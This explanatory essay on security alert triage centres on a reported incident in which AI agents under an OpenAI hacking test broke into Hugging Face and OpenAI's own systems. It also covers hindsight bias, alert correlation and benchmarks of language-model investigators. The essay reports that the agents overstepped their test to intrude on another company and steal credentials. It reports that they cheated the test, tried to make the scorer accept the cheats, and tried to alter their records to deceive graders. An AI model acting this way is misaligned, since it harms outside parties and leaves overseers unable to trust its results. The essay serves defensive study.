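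OpenAI has since introduced a system that monitors its models' written reasoning and pages staff about the most serious alerts at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof at SingHealth, where people waited to be sure of an attack before reporting it. The rule is workable for OpenAI because pausing an experiment loses the company time and money, while disconnecting a hospital network puts patients at risk.

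OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this judgment in hindsight, and in June its staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in but let the test continue. They could also have dismissed the port sweep as a false positive because it came from a test. The company also plans to require escalation for certain kinds of behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which more directly addresses the failure to act on an alert.

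### Two investigations of the same break-in

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, as a worried customer wanting to know whether the intruder had taken any of its data.

On 19 July the agents were still active and had gained extensive access to OpenAI's own systems. That day's alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, but its staff did not at first see a connection with Hugging Face. They later found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the story.

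Hugging Face then reported that the same outside account, and the name of one of OpenAI's servers, had turned up in its evidence. The two companies had matching clues, which the SolarWinds victims mostly lacked because the intruders used different addresses for each target. Neither company's monitoring could have made the match, since each company saw only its own side, so it took a phone call or a message about a specific list of credentials to connect them.

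Hugging Face may already have had the server's name when OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July. It isn't clear whether anyone had noticed it by then or would have understood its significance. If the companies had compared evidence that day, OpenAI might have stopped its tests two days earlier, before the agents got further into its own network.

### What the agents were trying to do

An analyst infers a human intruder's intent by asking what a thief or a spy would want. For AI agents, intent can mean several things. The people at OpenAI who set the test wanted to measure a model's abilities and did not intend to attack anyone. The agents' assigned task was to find and exploit flaws in a set of test programs, but they broke into another company. To predict the next step, a defender needs to know what result the agents' actions are directed at, but does not need to decide whether a program has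 intentions in the way a person does.

Hugging Face concluded in its July timeline that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. OpenAI gave a similar explanation. According to its figures, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents were apparently looking for help with problems they could not solve.

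A third account differs on what the agents wanted. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they inferred that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. A shorter summary with the same title as the report (Greenblatt, 2026) says that the agents developed a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats.

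This explains why the agents carried on after they had found a way to cheat, which the first account does not. A copied answer is no use if the scoring program rejects it. The three researchers also had access to the agents' recorded reasoning, while Hugging Face had only the traces on its network and some logs it had recovered from one of the agents' outside machines.

Such records can be unreliable. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined were spoofed. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to alter or erase their records to deceive the automated graders, but said that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately see. It also found that the models described these attempts very openly in their reasoning, which counts against the suggestion in Fortune (2026) that the AI did not know it was hacking and may not have considered its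 work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This narrower claim fits the limited damage better.

Hugging Face's investigators would have struggled to work out the motive during the attack. They described the intruder as one agent, but according to noze, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used the message board and around 700 took part in the attack. The agents tried different routes, repeated one another's work and abandoned most of what they started. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* quotes the Cloud Security Alliance's description of "paths no human would take". An analyst who expected a single plan could have read the theft of source code as espionage and the theft of cloud credentials as preparation for extortion.

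The data the agents selected was a better clue. The five customer datasets all seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym, and few people would want the answers to a hacking test unless their model was taking it. The State Department's analysts had drawn a similar conclusion from six mailboxes whose owners were all preparing the same trip. At Hugging Face, however, an analyst would have had to pick out the access to those five datasets from thousands of other actions, and more than one organisation could have been running the test.

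### Whether a wrong guess would have mattered

The models behind the intrusion belonged to a leading AI company, which had turned off their safeguards itself. On 16 July Hugging Face had wrongly guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. Whether the intruder was a spy, a criminal or a program trying to pass a test, Hugging Face's most urgent work was to cut off its access, replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines.

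Correctly guessing the intruder's goal would mainly have helped Hugging Face work out whom to call. If it had realised that the intruder was after the answers to ExploitGym, it could have asked the organisations that run the test whether any of their agents were missing. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, which Hugging Face could not do.

A wrong guess about who was responsible could also have had serious consequences outside the company. Schneier thought there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Government officials might have interpreted the same evidence as a hostile act. He also asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under America's main computer-crime law. A reader replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the case looked more like recklessness. A prosecutor would consider the intent of the people at OpenAI,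 and the agents' reasons for wanting the scoring program would hardly matter.

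## How much the cases prove: false alarms, hindsight and tests of AI investigators

The most serious objection to drawing lessons from breaches like those at Target, SingHealth and Capita is that people know about the alerts because the intrusions succeeded. If a faulty software update had set off the same alerts, the staff who dismissed them would have been right, and nobody would have held an inquiry. Analysts rightly dismiss enormous numbers of alerts, and those decisions leave no public record.

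Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 out of 100 serious breaches followed an alert that somebody had dismissed, and that the same organisations dismissed 900,000 other alerts in that period, all harmless. An inquiry into the breaches would find that nine in ten victims had a warning. But an analyst looking at the next alert needs to know the chance that dismissing it will lead to a breach, which is about one in 10,000.

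The successes are a biased sample too. When an analyst isolates a laptop and quickly stops an intruder, the result is a closed ticket, not a public report. FireEye's question about a second phone and the State Department's mailbox rule became famous because they exposed campaigns against many other organisations. Other teams may have asked thousands of employees about new phones and found no attack.

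A well-documented case can therefore show that a kind of failure happens, and how, but not how often. The Irish case comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same attack hit the health service, Beaumont Hospital and the Department of Health in one week and the three responded differently. But they differed greatly in size, and this is only one comparison.

### Signals, noise and hindsight

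Historians faced this problem before computer security existed. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, asked in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States even though American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes. She called the clues to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or contradictory information around them "noise". According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), she concluded that Americans didn't see the signals amid the noise. Many reports pointed to other targets, particularly in South-East Asia, and in November officials could not easily tell which reports would matter, though these were easy to identify after the attack.

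This describes Neiman Marcus well, where the alarms the intruders set off looked like the result of a faulty rule. It is a weaker defence where someone had already picked out the alerts that mattered. Beaumont sent the Irish health service two network addresses and asked about them, and at SingHealth an engineer told his manager that an attack was under way.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether knowing the outcome of an event changes how likely people think it was. He wrote in a chapter called *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book had strongly influenced him. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments. In the first, people read accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without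 a peace settlement. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different one of these outcomes had happened, and didn't tell a fifth group the outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

People gave a higher probability to whichever outcome they had heard about, even when the report was false. The reported outcome also changed which facts they considered relevant. In the second experiment, people who had been told the outcome tried to answer as they would have without it, but overestimated what they would have known. In the third, they overestimated what other people had known. Participants were largely unaware that hearing the outcome had influenced them.

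An inquiry into a missed alert resembles the third experiment, because people who know about the breach must judge what an analyst who didn't know about it should have seen. The bias is well known, but its size is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a typical person who knew the outcome would have given it a higher probability than about 73% of those who didn't know it. The other two, in 2024 and 2025, failed.

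Evidence from before anyone knew the outcome is the best protection against this bias. The SingHealth engineer's message, Beaumont's email and Capita's one-hour target all date from before the outcome was known. PwC's opinion that a team with modern tools would almost certainly have caught the Irish intruders came afterwards, although it may well be correct. Hindsight also affects the choice of evidence, because a timeline written after a breach leaves out the hundreds of other alerts that staff were reading that week.

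### Ordinary alerts

Few researchers have studied the alerts that never make the news. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security operations centre workers and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). Participants said their tools raised a great many false alarms, which people had to check by hand. The study collected opinions, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured rate.

Its most useful finding is that practitioners attributed most of these alarms to "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects something suspicious that turns out to have a legitimate explanation, such as a technician requesting the list of domain administrators. A more accurate sensor would not remove such an alert, because the detection was already correct. To close it properly, the analyst has to find out who made the request and why. Asking what someone is trying to do is therefore part of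 ordinary triage, as well as a way to catch sophisticated spies.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) studied that work more directly. They showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from that SOC and asked whether each was a true security problem and why. The employees were right in 83% of cases but hardly ever gave a correct justification. Twelve people in one SOC can't represent the profession, and the 83% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alarms were real. Still, an analyst who escalates an alert correctly but can't explain why gives the next person little information to act on.

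*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response firm. Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside party told them in 34%, according to a summary on the site Fixed Intel. The remaining 14% presumably heard from the attackers, for example through a ransom note.

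Half of the intruders went undetected for 14 days or more. The median time to detection was 146 days in 2015 and 11 in 2024, so detection is much faster than a decade ago despite the recent rise. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who hide in devices such as routers, which EDR software usually doesn't cover. The median for espionage was 122 days. Even 14 days is too long for many victims. The intruder at Capita, for example, needed only nine days to copy the data and start the ransomware.

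These figures come from organisations that hired Mandiant and leave out undiscovered intrusions. They also don't include the number of victims that had dismissed an earlier alert, which is needed to establish how typical Target or Capita was. For the longest intrusions, it may be impossible to find out whether an alert was dismissed, because some lasted nearly 400 days and organisations commonly delete their logs after 90.

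Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as signs of a coming second intrusion. In Ireland, the first intruders probably passed their access to a second group, and the median time between a break-in and such a transfer fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher's advice is good for an analyst with one Trickbot infection to deal with. But a SOC that already misses its deadline for three-quarters of its urgent alerts would gain nothing from marking more alerts urgent unless it also hired people or removed other work. Mandiant sells incident response, so it has less reason to dwell on this problem.

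### What joined alerts are worth

The example of weak signals at Hugging Face multiplied odds, using a simple form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the alerts = odds before × strength of alert 1 × strength of alert 2 × …

The strength of an alert is how many times more likely it is to fire on a compromised machine than on a healthy one. In another illustrative case, the odds again start at 1 to 10,000, but each alert has a strength of 100 instead of 10.

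| Alerts on the machine | Odds that it is compromised | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | about 1% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 to 1 | about 99% |

If three analysts on different shifts each receive one of the three alerts, they could all judge correctly and still lose the intruder.

A shared harmless cause can make the last figure far too high. Suppose each alert appears on half of compromised machines and 0.5% of healthy ones on a given day, which gives the strength of 100. Suppose also that a software update reaches one healthy machine in 1,000 that day and sets off all three alerts. In a company with 10,000 machines, about ten healthy ones will show all three. A single compromised machine would have only a one-in-eight chance of doing so. The chance that a machine with all three alerts is compromised is then about 1.2%, barely higher than with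 one alert.

An analyst can often rule out such a cause by checking whether other machines show the same alerts and whether IT staff installed anything that day. If there was no update, the probability returns to about 99%. The analyst can learn more from a few minutes of checking than from a fourth alert.

Alerts are also weaker evidence when they are spread over a longer period. If the software links any three alerts from the same month, each has 30 days in which to appear by coincidence, and about 14% of healthy machines will show any given one. Even if a compromised machine were certain to raise all three, a machine that showed all three would have only about a 3.5% chance of being compromised. Alerts that almost never have an innocent cause, such as one for a password-stealing tool, keep far more of their value as evidence over several weeks.

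Deciding when to act also takes more than a probability. A 50% chance of an intruder is enough to justify isolating a clerk's laptop but may not be enough to justify disconnecting a hospital. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies this kind of model to Pearl Harbor, treats the warning as the analyst's choice between alerting a superior now and waiting for more evidence while the situation changes. The right choice depends partly on how fast the situation is changing and on the superior's preferences.

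*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the benefit of joining alerts in a simulated company with 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. Each detection method could raise at most ten false alarms a day. When the software passed suspicion along the links between people, devices and services, it found 81% of the attacks that left traces in several parts of the network. Using the same signals without those links, it found 62%.

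The method has some protection against harmless causes: it gives less weight to rules that fire often, and it doesn't pass suspicion through anything with more than 150 connections, since a server that everybody uses would link everyone to everyone. But the simulation made the task easier by recording every log and supplying tables matching each device to its owner. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source without such tables, the methods found the testers playing the attackers only once within the limit. In the simulation, making the network ten times larger also halved the share of attacks found.

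### Tests of AI investigators

Joining alerts identifies a suspicious machine, but somebody still has to investigate it. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do this. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs. Each question gives the model one alert and asks for a fact connected to another alert from the same attack, such as the identity of an account. The model has to write database queries, learn how the tables fit together and trace the evidence from one alert to the other, usually within 25 steps.

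Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with 0.606 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. The older GPT-4o scored 0.293. A model gets partial credit for reaching an intermediate step, so the scores aren't the share of questions answered correctly. More capable models have come out since the test, so these scores are weak evidence of the technology's limits.

In a separate comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.459 when it could search only the alerts, 0.260 with both the alerts and the raw logs, and 0.213 with only the raw logs. The extra records made the evidence harder to follow. However, the researchers had built the questions from the alerts, which favours searching the alerts alone. Every question also comes with a starting alert and a definite answer, whereas an analyst doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

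*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish real investigation from "alert parroting", in which an agent restates the alert in different words. The researchers, who work for Amazon Web Services, tested their own agent on 794 cases adapted from 129 patterns in past incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. Amazon estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms.

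The agent did much worse at finding out what else the attacker had done. It reported 41.9% of the facts that an investigator should have discovered beyond the alert. That figure may be too high, because the paper's results for the four types of attack range from 18.0% to 41.9%, and their average must be lower than the highest. Counting every case equally gives an average of about 34%. The agent could therefore make the same mistake as the analyst who cleaned the payroll clerk's laptop, correctly confirming an infection but missing most of the intrusion. Part of the shortfall arose because the agent had only cloud-account logs, which don't record what runs inside a machine.

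*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* examined why agents dismiss real attacks by testing GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. It compared five ways of organising the model's work, and every version dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Empty search results were especially misleading, since they may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. One version dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

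Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions worse. On review, one version corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. The agents also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although a dismissal usually ends the investigation.

The researchers then divided the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, another runs the searches, a third challenges the verdict, and the fourth, a judge, decides or asks for more evidence. All four use a permanent record of the findings. The judge can close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation is sufficiently complete. This version missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless ones.

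That is a large improvement, but the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. It may therefore fit those alerts unusually well. All but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of noisy scanning, and the agents judged each alert separately. A test on the other attacks in the dataset would be more convincing.

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on 51 sets of system logs and found the opposite weakness, that several models treated normal activity as an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless log sections from a public dataset, while GPT-5 flagged 12. Lateral movement was the hardest task, and the best model found only 7 of 19 instances in that dataset. The researchers fed long logs to the models in sections and combined the answers,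 so a model could not connect events in different sections.

Language models aren't consistently too suspicious or too trusting, and the results depend heavily on the model, the evidence and the instructions. Tests that give models a starting point probably also overstate their ability. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a test in which agents had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints, and leading models failed badly. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises security tests that use multiple-choice questions, and instead gives models 51 days of records, seven days at a time. That is closer to real work, but the intruders in Ireland were quiet for five weeks between the first detection of their tools and their next burst of activity, so no seven-day window would have included both.

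### A correlation service or an owner for the question

One response to the missed alerts is to build a better service for linking them. It would receive alerts from every tool, group those that share a machine, account or address, and pass the combined evidence to a person. It would have a defined task and would not need to pursue goals of its own.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a general case for this kind of design in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that many separate services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources, could provide the same range of abilities as the single agent with broad, long-term goals that many people expected advanced AI to be. Developers could combine services for complicated work and have some check others, and people could still decide what the whole system was for. On this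 view, a SOC needs good services for detection, correlation, investigation and response, and good connections between them, but it doesn't need a single AI to take charge of an intrusion.

Canale's simulation is good evidence for limiting what each part of an alert-handling system may do. A language model used as an ordinary filter removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but also closed 31–44% of the attacks. In another system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when its confidence was very high. This system kept 61% of all attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new simulations, the system kept 57% of attacks, and the model closed four. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) also found that models investigated threats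 better with a standard sequence of steps than with open-ended reasoning.

Such a service might have helped the Irish health service a great deal, since nobody there linked Beaumont's warning to the antivirus supplier's emails. But it depends on what its designers have planned for, and Canale's system found just 17% of attacks of types that its tuning had not covered. One of the system's methods also halves an alert's weight every six hours, to stop old suspicions from building up. Capita's second detection came 29 hours after the first, when less than 4% of the first alert's weight would have remained. Reducing the weight more slowly would have preserved the link between the two, but would also have linked more unrelated alerts.

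The other view is that a person or system has to keep pursuing an unanswered question as the work moves from one stage to the next. The best evidence is FireEye's investigation, which continued from an unfamiliar phone to a supplier's software because the company still didn't know how the intruders had got in. SolarWinds connected two customers' reports in October 2020 but still didn't find the cause. OpenAI's staff traced the June port sweep to the right test before they let it continue. Better correlation would have added little in either case, because people had already made the connection. By 4 July it would have added nothing at SingHealth, where an engineer had already understood the attack.

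This view has a drawback that isn't apparent from the famous cases. Most open questions about alerts have harmless explanations, and FireEye needed more than 100 people to pursue one that turned out to be a real attack. An investigator who never closes a case is as unhelpful as one who closes every case. The GPT-4.1 experiment is also evidence against the idea that persistence alone helps, since the simplest version of the agent missed fewer attacks than versions that searched longer or reviewed their own decisions. The successful version kept a record of the evidence, had its decisions challenged independently and required more evidence before dismissing an alert.

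That system fits Drexler's proposal quite well, since each of its four agents has a limited job and the question stays in their shared record. A question can therefore be kept open without one AI that has a lasting goal. Keeping it open requires a rule about who may close it and on what evidence, and someone with the authority to spend more time on it. A correlation service doesn't provide these unless its designers include them, and an organisation could adopt them without any AI.

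The evidence for a bounded service is strongest where the clues sit in different tools and the logs are complete, and weak where a person has already understood the clues but has no time, authority or wish to act. A fair test of the two approaches would run for weeks, with shift changes, missing logs and many suspicious events that turn out to be harmless. It would measure how many intrusions each approach stopped and how much work each created, including investigations that found nothing.
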